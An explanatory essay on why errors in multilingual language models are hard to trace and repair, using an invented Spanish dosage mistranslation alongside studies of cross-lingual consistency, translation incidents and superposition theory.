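# Why errors in multilingual neural networks are hard to trace and repair

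## How a multilingual network works and what tracing an error means

A multilingual neural network is a computer program that handles text in many languages with a single set of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. Examples include translation systems and the large language models behind chat assistants. In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps so that the network gives higher probability to the text in its training data. Nobody sets the weights by hand, and the usual design does not reserve any weight for one word or one language. So when the network produces a wrong word in Spanish, the cause may lie in weights that it also uses for English and Korean, and correcting the error may also change its output in those languages.

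In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) built a multilingual network by taking a translation network designed for a single language pair and training it on several pairs together. They added an artificial token to the start of each input to name the target language. The architecture was otherwise unchanged, and all the pairs shared all the parameters. One advantage of this approach was that it needed fewer models. Google supported over 100 languages, so a separate model for each pair would in theory have meant about 10,000 models.

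In an invented example, a clinic uses a language model to write out prescriptions for patients. In English the model writes "Take one tablet once a day", which is what the doctor ordered. In Spanish it writes "Tome una tableta once veces al día", which tells the patient to take a tablet eleven times a day, because *once* is Spanish for eleven. The right wording was *una vez al día*. The sentence is grammatical, and a clinician who knows no Spanish would see nothing odd in it. The most obvious explanation is that the English word leaked into the Spanish, but the model might instead have got the number wrong for some other reason or picked up the phrase from badly translated pharmacy labels. The output alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

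### From the prompt to the next word

Suppose a user asks a model to translate "Take one tablet once a day" into Spanish, and the model has already produced *Tome una tableta*. The next word will determine the dose. Most current language models compute that word with a decoder-only transformer, a network that predicts text one piece at a time, each from the pieces before it.

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Johnson and colleagues usually used one vocabulary of 32,000 pieces for all the languages in a model. Such a vocabulary distinguishes tokens by spelling alone. If it contains "once" as a whole piece, the English adverb and the Spanish numeral are the same token. Johnson and colleagues found that context resolves this ambiguity in almost all cases. They also noted that even languages with entirely different scripts,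 such as Korean and Japanese, share some pieces for dates, names and numbers, and a dose instruction depends on its numbers.

The network then looks up each token's row in a table called the embedding matrix, and that row is the token's first hidden state. A hidden state is the list of numbers the network holds for one token after a given layer, or round of computation. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Many researchers say "residual stream" instead, which is the term in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) for the hidden state as it passes from layer to layer.

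A layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it. In the form that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives, with the normalisation steps absorbed, one layer computes

new h = h + A(h) + M(h + A(h))

where h is the hidden state, A is the attention step and M is a block of neurons known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Attention brings in information from other positions through several heads that work in parallel. At *tableta*, each head gives a weight to every position up to that one, and the weights sum to 1. The head multiplies the hidden states at those positions by a learned matrix and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. One head might put nearly all its weight on the English "once", but what it brings over also depends on the learned matrix. The matrix might pass on something like "a single time", or something closer to the spelling, which would favour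 copying the word unchanged.

The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons multiplies the hidden state by its own list of weights, sums the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum to get its activation. The neuron then adds a second fixed list of numbers, scaled by that activation, to the hidden state. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe a common interpretation, in which the first list detects a pattern in the text and the second makes certain continuations more likely. But there may be no single neuron that detects dose frequencies and makes the right Spanish phrase more likely, and a network may store more properties than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

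After the last layer the model uses only the hidden state at the final position, here *tableta*, because no other position has access to everything that came before. It multiplies this hidden state by an output matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(W_U h), so that the probability of token k is exp(score of k) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all tokens.

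If *once* scores 0.2 higher than *una* and no other token scores close to either, *once* gets a probability of about 55% and *una* about 45%. A small change somewhere in the 32 layers is enough to change the dose from one tablet a day (*una*) to eleven (*once*).

Tracing is possible because the final hidden state is the sum of the first one and everything that the heads and MLPs added. Ferrando and colleagues can therefore split any token's score into one contribution per component. For example, an engineer could learn that a head in layer 20 contributed 0.6 to the lead of *once* over *una*. This figure covers only the head's direct effect. An earlier component may add nothing directly to either score and still cause the error by changing what that head computes.

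The network does not look up a translation at any point in this sequence, and no row of any matrix stores the fact that "once a day" translates to *una vez al día*. The English and Spanish runs use the same weights but have different hidden states. Only measurement could show whether the Spanish run goes through English as a pivot language.

### What a phrase table made visible

Phrase-based translation, which neural systems displaced in the second half of the 2010s, did keep such statements, in a file. The manual of Moses, a toolkit for building these systems, prints this line from a small German–English table:

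das ist ||| this is ||| 0.8

In a phrase-based translation program, each line of the phrase table pairs a source phrase with a translation and gives the pairing a probability. The program has an option to mark each phrase of its output with the positions of the source words that produced it. For *das ist ein kleines haus* it prints "this is |0-1| a |2-2| small |3-3| house |4-4|", which shows that German words 0 and 1 produced "this is".

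An engineer could also check where the probabilities came from. Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003), in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*, collected phrase pairs from translated sentences whose words a program had aligned. They calculated each probability by dividing the number of times the two phrases occurred as a pair by the number of times the English phrase occurred with any foreign phrase. They got a table of about 3.2 million distinct phrase pairs from 320,000 sentence pairs, using phrases of up to four words. The table was too long to read through, but it could be searched. In the dose case, an engineer would find the row that pairs "once a day" with *once veces al día*, list the sentence pairs that contributed to its count, and delete the row.

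The table did not explain every output. For the five-word sentence above, Moses built 453 partial translations and discarded 272 of them early. The winning translation's total score was −28.9 on a logarithmic scale, of which −27.1 came from a separate model of English fluency and only −1.8 from the phrase table. A good row could therefore lose to a bad one that produced more fluent English, but Moses reported the two scores separately, so an engineer could see which had decided the result.

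Koehn and Knowles (2017) write in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* that the reason for a neural system's choice of word is "buried in large matrices of real-numbered values". Their comparison of a neural system with a phrase-based one also suggests that neural errors are harder to notice. The German verb *einkesselte* ("closed in on") was in neither system's training data. The phrase-based system left it in German, where any reader would spot it. The neural system translated it as "stabbed", in a sentence about police closing in on a man. The neural system was still more accurate over all unseen words, at 60.1% against 53.2%, so this example is not a reason to return to phrase-based systems. But some of the neural system's errors read like good translations, as the eleven tablets do.

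### An attempt to restore the lookup

Hendrik Strobelt of IBM told VentureBeat that older, rule-based software was like a phone book in which one could look up the rule behind an error and fix it. He and colleagues at IBM and Harvard wanted a replacement for neural translation. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) lists what an analyst could do with a rule-based system: identify the rule that caused the error, see which earlier examples had motivated it, and try alternatives. Their tool, also called Seq2Seq-Vis, offers a rough counterpart of each for neural systems.

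The work of a translation network can be divided into five stages. An encoder turns the source sentence into hidden states, a decoder does the same for the translation so far, attention links the two, a prediction step gives probabilities for the next word, and a search keeps a few promising partial translations and drops the rest. In one example, a network translated a German sentence that means "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets" as "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets", leaving out *dunkel* ("dark").

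The analyst checks each stage in turn. For a given hidden state, the tool shows the closest stored states from 50,000 training sentences. The neighbours of *dunkel* were mostly other uses of the word, so the encoder seemed sound. The neighbours of the decoder's states also supported "dark", and attention was concentrated on *dunkel*. The prediction step gave "to" a slightly higher probability than "dark", and the search kept too few candidates to try "dark". When the analyst forced the decoder to use "dark", the rest of the sentence came out right. Strobelt and colleagues concluded that the search was at fault.

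That verdict is disputable because the prediction step had ranked the wrong word first, and the search is at fault only if it is expected to correct such errors. Koehn and Knowles found that widening the search, the obvious general remedy, lowers translation quality past a certain point. The neighbours are weaker evidence than the sentence pairs behind a phrase-table row. They show which training sentences produce similar hidden states, but the network may have learned its mistake from quite different ones. Strobelt and colleagues themselves describe the training samples as a proxy. Their translation examples involved only German and English, so they did not address how a fix would affect a third language.

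### Three questions behind one word

Tracing an error can mean finding where in the computation it arose, which training data caused it, or what change would remove it without harming other languages. Researchers use different methods to study these questions. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats attribution to a model's components, to its training data, and to parts of the input as separate problems, and lists model editing among the applications of attribution.

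To explain an error in terms of the network's computation, an engineer would name a component, or a path through several, and support the claim with an intervention. If altering what a certain head adds at *tableta* changes the output from *once* to *una*, while the same alteration to other heads does nothing, that head contributes to the error. Correlation is not enough evidence, and Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2025) warned in their survey of the field, *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models*, that attention patterns and trained readouts of hidden states may give only correlational findings. Even a successful intervention may not show where the error began, because every late layer carries the error onward and any change late enough in the network can flip the word. The engineer also has to decide which outputs count as correct. *Tome una tableta al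 día* is good Spanish too, so a test that compares only *once* and *una* would miss a valid answer.

The standard counterfactual test for whether training data caused an error is to remove the suspect data, retrain the network, and see whether the error remains. For example, researchers could remove a batch of pharmacy labels with "once" left untranslated and check whether the retrained network still prescribes eleven tablets. Zhang and colleagues call the version that removes one item at a time leave-one-out attribution. It requires another training run for every item and misses interactions between items. If the corpus contains the same bad label twice, removing either copy alone may change nothing, so the method would miss both. Testing all combinations of n items would take 2ⁿ training runs, so in practice researchers rely on approximations.

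A repair has to pass more tests than the other two answers. It should correct the dose in this sentence and in paraphrases of it, leave *once* alone where it is the right Spanish word, as in *a las once* ("at eleven o'clock"), and leave English and every other language unchanged. That last condition may be hard to meet. Johnson and colleagues trained one model to translate from English into both German and French, and repeated the smaller German set until the two were equal in size. On BLEU, a score for overlap with human reference translations, German rose from 22.61 to 24.97 while French fell from 38.16 to 36.84. Rebalancing a whole training set is far cruder than a targeted repair, but the result shows that a change that helps one language can hurt another that shares its weights.

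Answering one question may not help with the others. The clinic could block every Spanish instruction with more than six doses a day, which would prevent the eleven-tablet error but reveal nothing about the network or its data. Or a retraining experiment could prove that the pharmacy labels caused the error, but their influence would still be mixed with that of all the other training data in the deployed model's weights, and the engineer couldn't remove it by deleting a row.

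## Errors observed from outside the model

The clinic would probably hear about the eleven tablets from a pharmacist or a patient, neither of whom can inspect the model's hidden states. Most testers also see only the model's outputs. They send it prompts in several languages and compare the replies. A model may answer the same factual question differently depending on the language of the question. It may also reply in a language the user didn't ask for or insert a foreign word into its reply, which researchers call language confusion. In translation, it may produce fluent text that means something different from the original. These labels describe outputs, and one error can fit several of them. The *once* (Spanish for "eleven") in the Spanish dose looks like a mistranslation, but it could equally be a stray English word.

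### The same question in two languages

Suppose the clinic asks a model ten multiple-choice questions about medicines in English and again in Spanish. The model gets seven right in both languages, one right only in English, one right only in Spanish, and one wrong in both. Its accuracy is 80% in each language, so accuracy alone would show no difference. Agreement, the share of questions with the same answer in both languages, is 70%, or 80% if the model picks the same wrong option in both languages on the question it gets wrong in both.

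It seems odd to give a model credit for repeating a mistake. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore uses a directional measure:

consistency = 1 − P(wrong in the other language | right in English)

In the example, the directional measure is 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%, whichever wrong options the model picks. *MuBench* (2025), a set of tests in 61 languages, by contrast treats similar answers as a sign of shared representations even when they are wrong. The directional measure suits a patient who wants to know whether a model that answers correctly in English will also do so in Spanish. Shared mistakes also matter for tracing errors, because a single cause might produce the mistake in both languages.

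In October 2025, Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad tested four models on 433 engineering questions in both Persian and English (*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, 2026). The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Model | Right in English | Right in Persian | Same option in both | Directional consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.6% | 79.2% | 83.4% | 90.3% |
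| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 78.3% | 82.7% | 91.2% |
| Grok 4 | 73.0% | 70.4% | 74.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.1% | 71.4% | 74.8% | 88.0% |

No model was significantly more accurate in one language than in the other. But each model answered between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions correctly in only one language, and these differences nearly cancelled out in the totals. Poor translation of the questions probably explains few of the differences, since only five questions had a difference in the same direction for three or more models.

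GPT-5 failed 56 questions in both languages, and the published percentages imply that it picked the same wrong option on about 46 of them. That is far more than chance would produce with three wrong options per question. The model may have used the same faulty knowledge in both languages, but a misread circuit diagram could also explain the match, because both versions of a question used the same formulas and figure.

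A larger weakness of the study is that Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad ran each condition once, so they could not separate the effect of language from variation between runs in the same language. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) partly avoids this problem by drawing 20 free-form answers per question from each of four models and comparing the whole distribution of answers between languages. It still found the models' factual behaviour unstable across languages.

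Models look much less consistent when a test requires correct answers in many languages at once. In *PolyFact*, Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) tested two fairly small models on four-option questions in 12 languages. Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 54.2% in nine high-resource languages and 42.3% in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili, but it got only 5.3% of the facts right in all twelve. OLMo-2-7B, whose training data is mostly English, got 1.7% right in all twelve. If Qwen's successes in the twelve languages were independent, its figure would be about 0.03%, so they are clearly correlated, though perhaps only because some facts are easy in every language.

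Von Rad and colleagues also report RankC, which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023. RankC compares the top of the model's ranking of candidate answers between two languages, while agreement compares only the first choice. On the same facts, Qwen scored 62.4 on RankC but only 5.3% on agreement. Measures of this kind also tend to rise with accuracy. As *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out, a perfectly accurate model is perfectly consistent, so showing that a method improves consistency requires a gain among pairs of answers that are equally correct.

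Newer models can be very consistent on some material. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports how eight models answered yes-or-no questions from Swiss votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, compared with 58.3% for a Llama model and 50.0% for a Mistral model. The Mistral model favoured "yes" on 17% of the votes in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. Political votes have no correct answers, so these rates provide little evidence about factual errors.

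Even on medical questions, people disagree about whether a difference between answers in different languages is an error. In the survey behind *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), 57% of medical professionals in the United States preferred answers adapted to the language of the question, compared with 35% in Germany and 47% in Spain. Adaptation could make sense where two countries recommend different vaccination schedules, for example, but it could not justify giving the wrong number of tablets.

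### Replies in the wrong language

Studies of language confusion still build on a benchmark that Marchisio and colleagues published in 2024. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) describes its two settings. In one, the prompt and the expected reply are in the same language. In the other, an English prompt asks for a reply in another language. The benchmark's line-level pass rate is the share of replies in which every line is in the right language.

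The measured error rate also depends on whether testers count words or whole replies. *TLPO* (2026) defines a word pass rate, the share of words written entirely in the target language's characters, and a response pass rate, the share of replies with no words in the wrong language. If a model writes 100 replies of 200 words each, and five of them each contain one foreign word, the word pass rate is 99.975% and the response pass rate is 95%.

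Large commercial models occasionally put characters from the wrong script in their replies. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports a translation test on languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, in which stray Latin characters appeared in 0.35% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.67% from GPT-5-Chat. The rate for Qwen3-235B was 5.07%, and 2.27% of its replies contained stray Chinese or Japanese characters.

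Neither a check on characters nor a check against a Spanish dictionary would catch the dose error, because English and Spanish share an alphabet and *once* is also a Spanish word. The published rates therefore mainly cover confusion that a reader would notice anyway.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so test results also depend on which part of the output the tester checks. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes results for a Qwen3 model on mathematics problems in eight languages. The model mostly gave its final answer in the right language, but for problems in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili and Telugu it often wrote the reasoning in English or Chinese. These results show which language the model wrote in, but not the language of the hidden states behind that text.

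### Three failures in deployed systems

In February 2025, Japan's public broadcaster NHK was streaming its English-language television news with automatic subtitles in other languages. During a report on the Japan–US summit, the Chinese subtitles used the Chinese name for the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. The Japan News' *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025) quotes one subtitle as "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands". An employee noticed the error. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, the service had displayed a warning that the translation was automatic and might be incomplete.

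NHK blamed the translation system, which used Google's AI. Jiji Press' *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025) reports that the broadcaster closed the service in every language instead of repairing the fault. No public account explains why the system produced that name. One plausible reason is that Chinese texts about the islands usually use it. If so, the system reproduced its training data faithfully, and the output was wrong only by NHK's standards.

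In July 2025 Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a message in Kannada mourning the actress B. Saroja Devi. According to Gulf News' *Siddaramaiah ‘passed way’*, Facebook's automatic English translation began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday". Meta apologised and said that it had "fixed an issue that briefly caused this inaccurate Kannada translation".

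The day after that statement, according to the BBC's *Meta apologises after auto-translated post declares India minister 'dead'*, the English text no longer reported the minister's death, but it now described the dead actress as the person who "paid his last respects". In both versions, the system had attributed an action to the wrong person. The only public explanation, which the chief minister's office attributed to Meta, was that the company's translation model had produced errors. The chief minister's media adviser had asked Meta to suspend Kannada translation until it improved, and Meta did not comment on whether it would.

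On 25 August 2025, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to some of the servers running its Claude models, and some users who wrote in English then got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to a performance optimisation that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Engineers rolled the configuration back on 2 September, according to the timeline in FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues*. The rollback fixed the fault without changing the network's weights. A user would have taken the symptom for ordinary language confusion, but an engineer would not have found its cause in the weights.

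### Taking the translation step away from an agent

Testers can also change what a model is allowed to do and see whether its behaviour changes. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (August 2026) did this in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* to find out how far models rely on English as a pivot language, one through which they route work in other languages. The experiment used agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools. These agents could call Search, Calc, Translate (into English), Summarize and Finish. The calls were only text, because the researchers never ran the tools.

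They gave each agent the same tasks in different languages and compared the lists of calls with this score:

S = 2M / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| and |B| are the lengths of the two lists, and M is the number of calls in matching stretches. If an agent writes Search, Summarize, Finish for an English task and Translate, Search, Finish for the Hindi version, then Search and Finish match, so M = 2 and S = 4/6, or 0.67.

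That number is hard to interpret without a baseline. When the same model repeated the same task in the same language at a moderate randomness setting, its two runs scored only 0.63 to 0.80 against each other. The Iranian exam study lacked this control. Lists from unrelated tasks still scored about 0.56 on average, because the lists were short and there were only five tools. With randomness off, agreement between languages was 71–73% of agreement within a language for all four main models. After a correction for chance, it was only 15–18%.

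For the test of English, Mukherjee and colleagues ran each of the four models under two altered conditions, one with Translate removed from the list of tools and one with Translate required as the first call on every non-English task. They then measured whether agreement between languages rose or fell.

Without Translate, raw agreement scores rose in all four models, but the rise was misleading because the agents also made fewer calls, and shorter lists score higher. Llama-4-Maverick's lists shrank from 4.08 calls to 3.09 while its score rose by 0.055. When the researchers reweighted the new lists to match the original lengths, the score fell by 0.051 instead. They also reweighted the original lists to match the new lengths, and accepted a result only if both calculations, shown in the table, had the same sign.

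| Model | Non-English tasks it opened with Translate unprompted | Change in agreement, Translate removed | Benchmarks where agreement fell | Change in agreement, Translate required | Benchmarks where agreement rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 84.3% | −0.023 / +0.066 | 4 of 6 | −0.011 / −0.012 | 2 of 6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 81.3% | −0.051 / +0.012 | 4 of 6 | +0.024 / +0.015 | 3 of 6 |
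| Gemma-3-27B | 69.6% | −0.043 / −0.035 | 4 of 6 | +0.064 / +0.067 | 5 of 6 |
| Sarvam-M | 42.8% | +0.002 / +0.006 | 1 of 6 | +0.011 / +0.019 | 5 of 6 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the more agents use the English step, the more they depend on it. Sarvam-M, a model specialised for Indian languages, used the step least, and removing it made no real difference to that model. The evidence for the other three models is weaker than the benchmark counts suggest, because only Gemma's overall result passes the researchers' own two-way check.

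The results for requiring the translation step are somewhat stronger. After testing Gemma and Qwen3, the researchers predicted that the requirement would help most often in models that rarely translated on their own, and they recorded predictions for Llama-4 and Sarvam-M before running them. How often the requirement helped each model followed the predicted order, but the size of the gains did not. Sarvam-M met the requirement on only 81.4% of the non-English tasks, and each condition was run only once.

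For some models, explicitly translating into English helps keep the later steps similar across languages, but similar steps are not always correct. In the same study, Qwen3 scored 99% in its best language and 33% in its worst on one test of common-sense reasoning, and on some benchmarks the models' accuracy was lower where their agreement was higher.

The experiment also never produced an agent that worked without English. When Translate was unavailable, Qwen3 and Llama-4 mostly called Summarize instead, which the researchers say also produces English. The notes the agents wrote between calls were about 99% plain Latin characters, even when the task was in another script. When Mukherjee and colleagues told two models to write these notes in the language of the task, the models did so in fewer than 1% of runs. The general instructions were in English throughout, which may have encouraged the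 models to use English.

A test of this kind also cannot locate a fault inside the network. The list of tools comes before the task, and attention lets every later token draw on it, so deleting one line can change the hidden states at every later position and in every layer. Any of those changes might explain the new list of calls. The network could also convert Hindi into something close to English in its hidden states without ever outputting a Translate call. Similarly, telling the clinic's model to restate each dose in digits before writing the Spanish might remove the eleven-tablet error without showing which component had produced it.

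## Theory: why internal directions need not match human concepts

Suppose an engineer copies out the hidden state at *tableta*, just before the clinic's model writes *once* where *una vez* belongs. In a model the size of Gaperon, she would have 4,096 numbers. There are three separate reasons not to expect one of them to stand for the number of doses a day. If one did, she could read it at every layer and find where it went wrong. First, a network can store more properties than its hidden states have numbers. Second, the numbers depend on a choice of axes that has no effect on the output. Third, two languages may divide up the same subject differently, so it may be unclear which concept she should look for.

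### Features as directions

Most of the theory starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) break into two claims in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first is that a hidden state breaks down into features, properties of the input that each make sense without reference to the others. The second is that each feature has its own direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as the hidden state. If feature i is present with strength xᵢ and has direction wᵢ, then

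h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Reading a feature means multiplying each number in the hidden state by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and adding up the products (the dot product). The frequency of a dose could therefore be a feature even if it contributes a little to all 4,096 numbers in the hidden state.

The best-known evidence that features correspond to directions comes from tables of word vectors. Mikolov and colleagues found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", which suggests a direction for gender. Another reason to expect directions is that a neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of the hidden state, so it can pick out a feature in one step if that feature lies along a direction.

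But the hypothesis does not imply that people have words for the features. Elhage and colleagues decided against defining a feature as a property that humans understand, because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described. They preferred to count any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, a definition they admit is slightly circular. Some features may not be single directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) cites recent findings of interpretable features with a more complicated geometry.

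### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions, is easiest to see with hidden states of only two numbers, which are points in a plane. Let feature A mark a dose instruction, B a football result and C a recipe, and give them directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the other two. The table shows the readings when different features are active at strength 1. The last column shows the readings after ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

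| Active features | A reads | B reads | C reads | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With only A active, the false readings for B and C are negative, so ReLU removes them and the result is exact. With A and B active, the reading for A is half its true strength. Looking along A's direction alone, one cannot distinguish this case from A being active by itself at half strength. With all three active, the directions cancel, and the hidden state is the same as for a text with none of them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same three directions for red, green and blue, and show that a dark red and a salmon pink map to the same point.

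Storing features this way is worthwhile if they are rarely active together. Suppose each is active in 1% of texts, independently of the others, and error is measured as the squared difference between the true strength and the reading. Two perpendicular axes would hold A and B perfectly but lose C, giving an average error of 0.01 per text. The triangle gives wrong readings only when two or more features are active together, and its average error is about 0.00015. If each feature were active in half of all texts, the average error would be 0.56 for the triangle and 0.50 for the two axes, so dropping C would be better.

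Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements without help. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature strengths x into fewer numbers and then restore it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the features' directions, and b is a list of offsets that can cancel small false readings. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were active less often. When the features were always active, it put the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare features, the best arrangement is the triangle above. Versions without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

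Larger spaces have far more room. For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two of them is at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

a result that Ivanitskiy and colleagues call the Welch–Rankin bound. For the triangle it gives 1/2. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions it gives about 0.016, so one unrelated feature might disturb a reading by less than 2%. The trouble is that many features may be active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied features that are simply on or off, and asked when a readout like the one above finds exactly the active ones. It works for almost all random combinations up to a size of order d/log n. A guarantee for every combination extends only to order √d, which for 4,096 dimensions is 64 before any constant factor.

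### Neurons that respond to several things

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, it cannot give each feature its own neuron, so some neurons must be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with ten features and five neurons to see when this happens. When each feature was active at least half the time, every neuron responded to one feature. When each was active 5–8% of the time, the five neurons represented eight features, and all five were polysemantic.

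*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, program code and proper names. An engineer who saw this neuron fire on a prescription would learn little from it, and switching it off would also affect every other text on which it fires. In their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe both neurons and hidden states in large language models as often polysemantic in this way. This is why researchers train sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features.

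Superposition also complicates the connections between features. In the triangle, increasing A lowers B's reading by half as much, even though doses and football are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study such connections in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and now regard them as a central obstacle to getting from an explanation of one prompt to an explanation of how the model works in general. An engineer might correctly explain the error in the clinic's sentence and still not know which other sentences go wrong for the same reason.

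### The choice of axes

Even a network with one feature per dimension would not have to keep each feature in its own number. Let Q be a rotation matrix, so that Qᵀ undoes Q and QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Replace every hidden state h with Qh. An MLP computes W_out σ(W_in h), where σ is the nonlinear function inside the neurons. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), which follows earlier work by Ashkboos and colleagues, gives the compensating change in the weights: W_in becomes W_in Qᵀ, and W_out becomes QW_out. The MLP then adds

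QW_out σ(W_in QᵀQh) = Q · W_out σ(W_in h)

to the hidden state. The neurons get the same input as before, and the MLP's contribution is the old one, rotated. The attention matrices need the same treatment. Finally the output matrix W_U becomes W_U Qᵀ, so the scores are W_U QᵀQh = W_U h, exactly as they were.

In a small example, the hidden state is (3, 1), the output row for *una* is (1, 2) and the row for *once* is (2, −2). The scores are 5 and 4. Rotating the hidden state and both rows by 90 degrees changes the hidden state to (−1, 3) and the rows to (−2, 1) and (2, 2), but the scores are still 5 and 4. An engineer who had labelled the first number in the hidden state "doses per day" would see it change from 3 to −1 while the model's behaviour stayed the same.

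*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) found numerically that this cancellation held to about 14 decimal places. Rotating the hidden states without adjusting the weights did change the output. Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) applied the effect in *Privacy from Symmetry*. A user rotates the first hidden states with a secret matrix and sends them to a server whose weights have been rotated to match. In tests on GPT-2 and Llama models, an attacker with ten guesses per token recovered over 35% of tokens from ordinary hidden states but at most 1.3% from rotated ones. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, rose by only 0.4%.

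Values cannot be rotated freely where a function treats each number separately, as ReLU does inside the MLP. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). A rotation at this point would therefore change what the network computes, so Yukhimchuk and colleagues only reorder the neurons inside the MLP. Elhage and colleagues say that such layers have a privileged basis, meaning that their axes are special, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for those axes. Features are somewhat more likely to line up with these axes, but superposition can still prevent it.

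Normalisation, which rescales the hidden state before each step, also affects whether the rotational symmetry holds. The older LayerNorm breaks it by subtracting the average of all the numbers, which singles out one direction. RMSNorm, used in Llama models, divides by the hidden state's overall size, and *QuaRot* (2024) points out that rotation leaves this size unchanged. Yukhimchuk and colleagues still had to replace RMSNorm's separate scaling factor for each number with a single factor.

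The choice of axes matters less for comparisons between languages, because the same rotation applies to the English and Spanish hidden states. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so two states that were similar remain similar. The argument does undermine claims about single positions in the list, such as the idea that the 1,207th number should mean the same thing in two separately trained models. It shows that the output does not require the individual numbers to mean anything, though they may still be meaningful in a particular trained model.

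### Several explanations for one network

Rotation produces different weights with the same outputs, but more than one explanation may fit even a single fixed set of weights. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to search almost completely. It had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. A programmer could write XOR as "at least one input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers wanted to know which of these methods the network used, and which parts of the network carried it out.

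They listed every part of the network that gives the right answers on its own, and found 85. They then labelled the neurons in each part with logic gates that fitted their activations. There were about 536 valid labellings per part on average, or 45,543 in all. Next they took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could play the role of each step. A match counted only if replacing a neuron's value with one from another run changed the output just as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

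The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled parts per network went from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates. A multilingual network also uses the same weights for many tasks, which might limit the number of explanations too, but results from four logic gates are weak evidence for this.

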